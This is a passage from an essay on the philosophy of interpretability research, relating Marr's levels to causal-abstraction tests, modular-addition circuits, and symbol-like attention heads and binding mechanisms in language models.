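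The papers also disagree about what counts as machinery. The weights of the two heads carry out the rule for continuing a sequence, but the same weights and multiplications are also a procedure that different chips could carry out. Rumelhart and McClelland made a similar point about their own model when Broadbent called it physiological. This dual role seems to explain much of what Ku and colleagues mean when they say that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. The line is clear enough once we specify which procedure we are asking about.

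The most important reason is that Marr's levels describe a whole system, and an induction head is a part of one. Calling the head implementational doesn't tell us whether we are explaining the model or the head. We can ask Marr's questions about the head itself, as we did about a full adder. Kästner and Crook avoid this difficulty by following Craver and dividing components into smaller components. But their scheme has no separate place for the rule that the two heads follow together.

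The history of the word "mechanistic" probably adds to the confusion. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that language researchers first used "mechanisms" to mean a model's "internal algorithmic implementation", with Marr's levels in mind. But it also reports that the field takes its name from causal mechanisms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses both ideas, since its subtitle refers to "algorithmic understanding" and its text describes a network as a complex system made up of multiple mechanisms.

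*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) extends Marr's scheme to compare theories of consciousness. It uses five levels of functional description, ranging from a system's behaviour to its relation to its environment. The hierarchy is based on multiple realizability and on supervenience, which means that nothing can differ at a higher level without a difference at a lower one. Both are ideas about realization, although a description that includes the environment also covers more than the original system.

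Kästner and Crook want interpretability to provide what they call *holistic* explanations, which would show how all of a network's functionally relevant components work together. Such an explanation would describe both the parts and the whole. Most existing work covers much less. The curve circuit is a small part of an image classifier, and Holtzman and Tan point out that studies of the internals of language models have mostly dealt with simple, constrained behaviour.

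## When does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

The hand-designed circuit that continues "Zel Korin wrote to Zel" follows its rule because we chose its weights. A real language model gets its weights from training, so a claim that it follows a particular algorithm needs evidence.

A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm without implementing it. Suppose a network always adds three digits correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, add all three at once, or store the answers to all 1,000 possible sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs *behavioural faithfulness*, and distinguish it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the steps of the explanation to match what happens inside the network.

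Finding the right information inside the network isn't enough either. Researchers often use a *probe*, a separate model trained to predict some quantity, such as the sum of the first two numbers, from the network's activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe succeeds even though the information it finds has no effect on the output.

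### Swapping an intermediate result

We distinguished the ripple-carry adder from the lookahead adder by forcing one carry to 0. *Causal abstraction* turns this kind of test into a definition. It is a formal relation in which interventions on a high-level model match corresponding interventions on a network.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of adding three numbers. The high-level model first computes S = a + b and then S + c. We hypothesize that a certain group of neurons in the network holds S. To test this, we run the model on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), so the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We then make the same replacement, called an *interchange intervention*, in the network. We record the activity of the chosen neurons when the input is (4, 5, 6), insert it while the network is processing (1, 2, 3), and check whether the output is 12.

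One successful swap proves very little, and this one is particularly uninformative. If the neurons held b + c instead, the network would add 5 + 6 to the original 1 and also get 12. A different second input does better:

| What the swapped neurons hold | Output with (4, 5, 6) inserted | Output with (4, 7, 9) inserted |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
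| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, a million pairs in this case. The neurons that hold c have to pass the same test.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general definition. It starts with an *alignment*, which has two parts. The first assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm and may leave some neurons over. The second is a map for each group, which translates the group's activity into a value of the variable. Let τ translate a state of the whole network into a state of the whole algorithm, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that has a translation,

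$$\tau\big(\text{network after } i\big) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

In the example, *i* inserts the activity from (4, 5, 6), and ω(*i*) sets S to 9. We should reach the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers usually report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

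$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If both inputs in every swap are the same, this measure is simply how accurately the network matches the algorithm. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the measure as graded, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that work on large models can realistically aim only for approximate abstraction.

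What counts as a good score depends on the task. Suppose we test the hypothesis a + b on neurons that actually hold b + c. The outputs will match only if a and c differ by the same amount between the two inputs, which is true of 6.7% of the million pairs. If a task has only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis can score about 50%. An average score also doesn't show which inputs the hypothesis fails on. Geiger and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input, while failures on others matter less.

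*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it adds three numbers from 1 to 10. It measures the accuracy of rival intermediate sums at each layer, because one layer may still represent the numbers separately while a later one represents their total.

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in ways that make the answer hard to guess. A network based on the language model BERT and a simpler network both got over 99% of the training examples right, but on new examples the BERT network scored 88.5% and the simpler one 46.3%. The researchers then tested whether each network first computes how matching phrases, such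 as the objects of the two sentences, are related and uses the result to reach its answer. Using the swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed this procedure, but they found no such structure in the simpler network. The procedure is a plausible explanation of why the BERT network did better on new examples, although comparing two networks can't rule out other explanations.

### Realization or composition?

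Many patterns of activity can map to the same value. The neurons for S might be in slightly different states after 4 + 5 and after 3 + 6, but both states count as S = 9. The relation between the network's states and the algorithm's states is realization, and passing the test is evidence that this relation holds.

Composition is involved only if we can locate those states in identifiable parts of the network, as we can in a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. Its input is a row of four shapes. The network checks whether the first two shapes match and whether the last two match, then answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Four neurons in the first hidden layer hold the result for the first pair, and four others hold the result for the second. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to replace a given pair's result with the result from another input, and 531,441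 ways to replace both. The network's answer matches the algorithm's every time. Here each group of four neurons is a working part of the network, at a lower level of mechanism than the whole network as it answers the question.

After training a network on this task, the researchers couldn't tell from its weights whether it followed the same algorithm. They had to look for directions in its activity, using *distributed alignment search*. This method trains a rotation of a layer's activity so that the effects of swapping values along the rotated axes match the algorithm as often as possible.

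A layer of two units can show why this may be necessary. Suppose the layer represents S along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along (−0.8, 0.6). For (1, 2, 3), both S and c are 3, so the activity is

$$3\,(0.6,\;0.8) + 3\,(-0.8,\;0.6) = (-0.6,\;4.2)$$

For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and c is 6, and the activity is (0.6, 10.8). The next layer reads both directions and adds the results, which amounts to multiplying the units' activities by −0.2 and 1.4 and summing. If we swap in only the first unit's activity from this run, the output is 5.76. If we swap in only the second's, it is 15.24. If we replace the first direction's coefficient of 3 with 9, the activity becomes (3, 9) and the output is −0.6 + 12.6 = 12. The layer realizes S, but neither unit alone holds it. A direction is a working part only if we stretch that term to include features.

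The map can also leave out too much. Another network in the 2023 paper finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three units compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, with 0 in place of any negative result, and the output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify this to an algorithm that checks which number is larger and outputs that number. They present the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, and it predicts every output correctly, but it seems to predict the wrong output after a swap. If the network runs on (7, 4) but its first two units take their values from the input (2, 9), those units become 0 and 7, and the output is (0 + 7 + 11)/2 = 9. In the algorithm, the same swap changes only which number counts as larger, so it predicts 4. The network's output depends on the size of the difference, which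 the algorithm leaves out.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number *n*. On a clock face *n* is 12, so 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task, and the networks at first seemed to have learned quite different algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two studies from 2023. In the first, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined transformers with one hidden layer. They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Adding angles requires multiplication, because

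$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The networks used three to eight such circles, each with a different *frequency*. At frequency 5, for example, each step from one number to the next covers five times the angle it covers at frequency 1. Ablation experiments supported this account. Researchers now call the circuit a *clock*.

In the second study, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other training settings produced a circuit they called a *pizza*. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives the answer, 4. But 12 o'clock and 6 o'clock are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The network needs circles of other frequencies for such pairs. Some networks contained both kinds of circuit.

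The two circuits have different intermediate states. The sums 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 have the same answer, and the clock circuit is in the same state after adding the angles of either pair. The pizza circuit averages the two numbers' points on the circle, and this average is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge for 1 and 3, but only halfway for 0 and 4.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both circuits are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, but only 10 satisfies both.

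This works exactly only if *n* has suitable factors, and a prime number such as 59 has none. The networks seem to use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network combines several circles. A simplified formula for the score of a candidate answer *k* is

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}\,(k - a - b)\right)$$

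where *m* is the number of frequencies and $f_\ell$ is one of them. The correct answer gets 1 from every frequency. For *n* = 59, the scores for the correct answer and two wrong ones are:

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Wrong by 1 | Wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 20 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.94 |
| 1, 20 and 8 | 3 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than neighbouring answers. Frequency 20 separates it from the answer that is wrong by 1 but not from the one that is wrong by 3, and frequency 8 separates it from that one too.

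To test their proposal, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, using many values of *n* and training settings. In networks with one hidden layer, a single wave could describe the input to most neurons. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks remained as accurate as before in most settings. The later layers of transformers required a more complicated mixture of waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, as the theory predicts. When *n* was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that match its factors.

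At Marr's computational level, the networks agree because researchers trained them all to compute the same thing. At the implementational level, their weights differ. The interesting agreement is at the algorithmic level, and whether we find it depends on how much detail we include. Adding angles and averaging points are different procedures, but both can be ways of narrowing down the answer on several circles. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard graph search algorithm, which programmers can write with different data structures. Similarly, our two adders both work out the carries and then the digits, but they find the carries differently.

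The shared description excludes some obvious procedures, so it is not trivial. For example, a person would probably add the two numbers and subtract *n* if the total was too large, which involves no circles, frequencies or sets of candidate answers. The evidence from fitted waves shows that the waves preserve what the network needs to give the right answer. Unlike a successful swap, it does not directly show that a particular intermediate result has the effects the abstract algorithm predicts.

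### Two algorithms, one network

Different networks, or at least different circuits, implement the Clock and Pizza algorithms. A single circuit might also pass the tests for two algorithms, which would be more awkward.

Suppose one layer of a network has three units that hold a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once. To test the hypothesis that the first two units together hold a + b, we can replace their values with those from another input. The network then adds the new a and b to the old c, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis that the last two units together hold b + c also passes every such test. Both algorithms therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

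The two hypotheses are compatible as claims about realization. A pile of four coins and a pile of five together realize the property of being nine coins, whether or not anyone counts them. The hypotheses conflict only as claims about which addition the network carries out first, and the test alone doesn't support that stronger kind of claim.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They used very small networks so that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether only the first or only the second is 1.

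The team tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, then work out what its neurons compute. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second was to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables. The team tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network. Both had an accuracy of 100%, and each matched in more than one place in the network.

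These networks are tiny, so we can't infer from the results how often the problem occurs in language models. But a larger network has far more groups of neurons to try, and researchers can check only a small fraction of them. If they stop at the first algorithm that fits, they won't find out whether another fits equally well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. This seems reasonable for the network with three separate units, since both hypotheses correctly predict what happens when we swap the relevant pair. But it doesn't tell us the order of the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation to give states that closely match the network's activity at each layer. This standard is stricter, but we still need a map to compare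 a state like "S = 9" with a list of activities.

### When the map does the work

So far the maps have been simple, such as an addition or a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow any map that we can reverse. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs it, at least for swaps that take their values from other inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

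- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network performs the task correctly.

In outline, the second assumption lets the map work like a lookup table, identifying the input from a layer's activity and calculating whatever variable the algorithm needs. The third assumption deals with swaps. Suppose a network adds b + c first, but we claim that it adds a + b first. When we insert S from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3), the algorithm predicts 14. The map only has to turn the swapped values into some state from which the rest of the network will output 14. The test then succeeds because of the map, not because the network adds a and b first.

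Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind. They first used a two-pair version of the task, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. The network had three layers and was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the accuracy of the swaps fell substantially in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

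Their second task used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. With random weights, the alignment reached 100% for models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

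The exception was an algorithm for the pairs task that begins by copying the first item, which scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it. So a map that the theorem guarantees may still be hard to find in practice, though that is little reassurance if a larger map would work.

### Which maps should count?

A circuit implements an abstract adder only under a *suitable* mapping, and these results show how much depends on that word. Researchers can restrict the maps in several ways, each with its own assumption:

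| Restriction | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own neurons | Single neurons are the natural units of representation | Many neurons help to represent several things |
| Each variable has its own directions | Networks represent things linearly | There is evidence that they represent some things non-linearly |
| The map must be simple for the accuracy it achieves | Simpler maps are more likely to reveal the network's own code | Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow |
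| The map must work on new inputs | We know which new inputs the algorithm should cover | A map may work on new sentences but fail on new names |

Geiger and colleagues are reluctant to build the second assumption into the theory because it could hide real structure. They would let researchers choose the units of analysis and treat each choice as a hypothesis to test. This approach is attractive, but Sutter and colleagues show that a high score on swaps is a weak test of that hypothesis if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

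The experiments with Pythia give some support for using linear maps. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. An eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect before, during and after this, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The linear map was probably detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model. They recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to think that the relevant features are linear.

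Testing on new inputs is probably the most useful of the four restrictions, because it tests for maps that work like lookup tables. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names but failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so this failure is good evidence that the map had memorized something about particular people. Running the same search on an untrained network is also useful. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score can't be evidence of what it learned.

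None of this resolves the ambiguity in the network with three separate units, because its maps are linear, simple and correct for every input. To find out whether a network adds a and b first, we can look for a part whose activity depends only on their sum, and so is the same for 4 + 5 as for 3 + 6. None of the three units meets this condition. But if any direction counts as a part, the direction that gives the first two units equal weight meets it. The test is informative only if we can identify the part, such as a neuron or an attention head, without using the algorithm we are trying to confirm.

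## At which level do the symbol-like processes of language models belong?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only a classical architecture could explain why anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". But current language models that can handle one of these sentences can usually handle the other too.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols at Marr's algorithmic level. They suggest that logic, grammar and other symbolic systems describe the problem a mind has to solve, and that something more like a neural network solves it approximately.

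### Symbols as a description of the problem

Part of the evidence Griffiths and colleagues give is that networks can combine familiar ideas in new ways. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Newer architectures alone don't explain this ability, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data may still fail to generalize systematically. Griffiths and colleagues attribute it partly to scale and partly to *meta-learning*, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems and so gets better at generalizing from a few examples. The ability is still unreliable, and a misspelling or a change in capital letters can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

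Networks also produce sentences that are not in their training data. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. Some of this novelty could come from mistakes, but language models generally follow the rules of syntax.

The evidence about learning is more mixed. Suppose "1, 2 → 3" is a valid string. We might guess that "3, 4 → 5" is also valid, or that "3, 4 → 3" is, because it reuses a character. Our guess depends on our *inductive biases*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one conclusion when several fit the data. Language models can pick up a rule from a few examples in a prompt, as people can, but only after training on trillions of words. People need perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, and models trained on that amount are much less impressive.

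This reverses the older way of assigning symbols and networks to levels:

| | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, in Marr's terms | The inferences people can draw | Rules that operate on structured symbols | Possibly a network |
| Griffiths and colleagues | A symbolic system, such as logic or a grammar | Network-like processes that approximate it | Neurons or computer chips |

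Both assignments are possible because a formal system isn't specific to one level. The rule "From P&Q, infer P" might be used to define which inferences are correct or to describe a step that someone carries out.

One difficulty is that Griffiths and colleagues take the computational level to describe an ideal solution, whereas Marr meant it to describe the function a system actually computes. For example, arithmetic describes the task of counting letters better than it describes what GPT-4 does when it counts them.

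A bigger difficulty is that their argument treats networks as an alternative to symbols. If a language model behaves systematically because it runs a symbolic procedure inside, its success is not a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Griffiths and colleagues accept that evidence of such a procedure could support symbols at the algorithmic level, and one of the five, Taylor Webb, has helped to find such evidence.

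### Heads that turn words into variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models short patterns of arbitrary tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Each model saw two complete examples of one pattern and had to finish a third. After "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", for example, the answer is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, an open model, was right 95% of the time.

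An ordinary induction head can't do this, because there is no earlier "ixe" for it to find. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the job in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third token of each complete example with the first two and record which one it matches. Both "iac" and "ptest" get the label A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look back at these labels from the end of the prompt and predict that another A comes next.
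3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it.

The label A is a *variable*, because it stands for whichever token fills a role. To check that the first two kinds of head carry variables and not particular tokens, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
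|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have "iac" and "ptest" in third place, but they are As in the ABA prompt and Bs in the ABB prompt. The researchers ran the model on the ABA prompt and replaced a head's activity at those places with its activity from the ABB prompt. This should change nothing if the head carries only the token, but if it carries the variable, the model should become more likely to answer "ixe". For the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped "ks" and "ixe", so that a successful replacement had to change the token itself.

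They measured how far each replacement shifted the model's preference between the two answers:

$$s = (\text{score of ixe} - \text{score of ks})_{\text{after}} - (\text{score of ixe} - \text{score of ks})_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose "ks" scores 10 and "ixe" scores 6 before the replacement, and they score 9 and 7 afterwards. Then *s* is −2 − (−4) = 2, although the model still answers "ks". A positive score therefore shows that a head pushes the answer in the predicted direction, not that it decides the answer by itself. Removing heads had a larger effect. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all the heads in the model to do as much damage with low-scoring heads from the same layers.

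Yang and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the output of the abstraction heads or the symbolic induction heads, then tested it on entirely different tokens. It was over 98% accurate, so part of the output represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. The rest carries some information about particular tokens. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the model more likely carries out an approximate version of the three steps. The later version leaves this open.

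The team tested 13 models from four families. The four GPT-2 models did badly at the task and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. The other nine were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The same three stages appeared in letter-string puzzles and in verbal analogies that used opposites or synonyms. But different verbal relations often depended on different heads, so the models don't seem to have a single set of heads for variables of every kind.

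### Do other networks develop the same heads?

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the three stages in three families of models and found that the circuit already works when a prompt contains too few examples for the model to answer well. Inserting activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the prompt had no examples, and from 17% to 88% when it had one. Wessel also inserted *function vectors*, patterns of activity that represent a task. Yang and colleagues had found that the heads that produce these vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. The vectors raised accuracy with no examples to as much as 86%, but this depended on the retrieval stage being intact, which is decent evidence that induction and retrieval are separate processes.

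A second follow-up only partly replicated the original findings. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 only on ABA and ABB patterns. Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the networks had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the final token's vector held the two tokens of the unfinished example along different sets of directions, and the later layers rotated the vector or left it unchanged, depending on the rule. It is as if the first token lay along one axis, the second along another, and the output depended only on the second axis. A quarter turn would then change the answer from the second token to the first.

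Li and Webb also swapped the average activity for ABA with the average for ABB at the third token, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. They call this the *flip rate*. It depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

| What they varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
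| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens that always play the same role in training | All of them: near 0% | None of them: 98% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed on new prompts. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 handled new prompts well when their flip rate was still 5%. They were apparently relying on some statistical shortcut, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. So a network can complete the patterns correctly without the kind of representation that the swap is designed to detect.

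Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols, such as the way attention compares tokens. The flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although Li and Webb don't know how it does the task internally.

### Who loves what?

The model can retrieve "ks" only if it has already linked "ks" to A. This linking is called *binding*, and it was a central problem for connectionists in the 1980s. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a model gives bound items the same abstract label. If the text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, "Ann" and "pie" might both carry label 2. The model still matches each person to the right food after the vectors for "jam" and "pie" are swapped, because each vector includes its label. *Representational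 Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that activity encoding the order of the items also affects binding, so the labels may encode little more than "first" and "second".

That would make a model's memory for a long list depend on how well it keeps track of positions. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
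- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers took the activity at the last token of the second text and inserted it into the first text. If this activity encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it already points to the answer from the second text, the model should answer "pie". They call these three possibilities the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

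The models used all three mechanisms. In a small Gemma model with 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the other two mechanisms mattered more, and many of the remaining answers came from places near the one the inserted activity specified. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

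The reflexive mechanism is needed, despite looking redundant, because a token in a transformer can take in information only from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked "tea". Instead, an earlier step has to find Tim and leave a pointer to him. Marr said that hardware and algorithm are loosely coupled, but here they are coupled fairly tightly.

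### Are the symbols in the parts or in the whole?

The two notions of level give different answers about each of these findings:

| Finding | What it shows about the whole network | What it shows about the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Models write new grammatical sentences | It approximates a grammar by some procedure | Nothing |
| Removing abstraction heads ruins pattern completion | Its procedure depends on what these heads do | The heads are working parts |
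| A network without attention has a flip rate of 100% | Something that represents the rule affects its answers | Very little, since nobody has located the units responsible |
| Position is unreliable in the middle of a list | It looks things up by a mixture of cues | One token's vector carries all three cues |

An abstraction head is at a lower level of mechanism than the completion of the pattern. In a language model, the components that handle variables are parts of a network whose overall activity is predicting the next token, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network might be at a level below symbolic thought.

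In Marr's scheme, "label the roles, predict the next role, fetch the token" is an algorithmic description because it gives the procedure by which the whole network completes the pattern, even though Ku and colleagues list attention heads at the implementational level. Li and Webb's rotating networks follow a different procedure at this level of detail, but the procedures are the same if we say only that both kinds of network work out the rule and then apply it.

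The statement "the third token repeats the first" describes the task, so it is more abstract than either procedure. It is true of a model with retrieval heads, a network that rotates vectors and a network with no attention. Griffiths and colleagues can therefore be right that symbolic systems describe the problem, whatever researchers find inside the networks that solve it. But the discovery of abstraction heads doesn't follow from their view, and it complicates the other half of that view because, in Llama at least, something like a symbol is also part of the procedure.

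### What each side can claim

A classicist can now point to real networks that handle variables. Llama doesn't complete "ks ixe" by associating one token with another, since it has no learned association between these two. Yang and colleagues see their results as a partial vindication of Fodor and Pylyshyn, insofar as they suggest that networks can acquire these abilities *only* by developing symbol processing of their own. "Only" seems too strong, because the removal experiments show that these models need these heads, not that every network would. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies also succeeded for a while without showing the usual signs of such heads.

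But a classical architecture also needs symbols that combine into larger symbols, to any depth. Nothing in an ABA pattern is nested inside anything else. When only two patterns are possible, the label A might just mean "copy the first token". Li and Webb's ten-rule networks learned longer patterns such as ABCBA, but these are also flat sequences. The pattern and binding experiments are therefore much better evidence for roles and pointers than for a language of thought.

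A connectionist can claim that nobody built the variables in, since networks learned them from varied data even when their architecture did little to encourage it. The symbolic description is also only approximate, much as Smolensky expected. A database would find Ann's drink equally well in the second row or the eleventh, but a language model might not. Griffiths and colleagues add that known circuits are often brittle. One circuit correctly continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but fails if the syntax changes slightly.

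These errors also count against calling the network a *mere* implementation. Someone who knew only the symbolic procedure would have no reason to expect more errors in the middle of a list, or wrong answers that come from nearby pairs. To predict these patterns, we need to know how the model represents position.

On the other hand, a connectionist can't say that the variables exist only in the researchers' description of the task, because replacing the activity that represents A with the activity that represents B changes what the model does in the direction the symbolic account predicts. Another account might predict the same changes, since one network can pass the tests for more than one algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between the view that networks implement traditional symbolic systems and the view that networks make symbols unnecessary. They say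 that deciding where will take better experiments and philosophical work on when one system implements another.

We also don't know how much of what language models do depends on such heads. None of these studies examined a model writing a proof in verse. The models Yang and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier, and the much stronger models of 2026 may work differently.

### Does anything follow for human minds?

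ABA and ABB patterns come from research on infants. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds can learn such rules, and researchers have used the task to argue that people process symbols. If a network can learn the task without built-in rules, the task is weaker evidence that people are born with symbolic machinery. It could still be evidence that they have such machinery by seven months, particularly if the networks succeed by acquiring something similar.

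The networks' training makes the comparison harder, because language models learn from computer code, mathematics and trillions of words of text that infants have never read. Griffiths and colleagues say that modern networks produce humanlike behaviour of this kind only when they learn from data that symbolic systems generated. Children also encounter language and later mathematics, but people had to invent these systems, and a network that learns from them can't show how people did so.

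Brains don't have attention heads, but they could still follow the same procedure as language models. Shared mistakes would be some evidence that they do. Both people and language models are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, and Yang and colleagues wonder whether approximate symbols are the reason. Nobody has shown this, and a strictly symbolic reasoner that also drew on its beliefs might make the same mistake.

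Lists may offer a better test. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, but many kinds of memory could produce that pattern. The mistakes they make in the middle would be more informative. If someone who forgets what Pete loves usually names something from a neighbouring pair, that would fit a positional mechanism like the one in the models, whereas mistakes drawn equally from all over the list would not.
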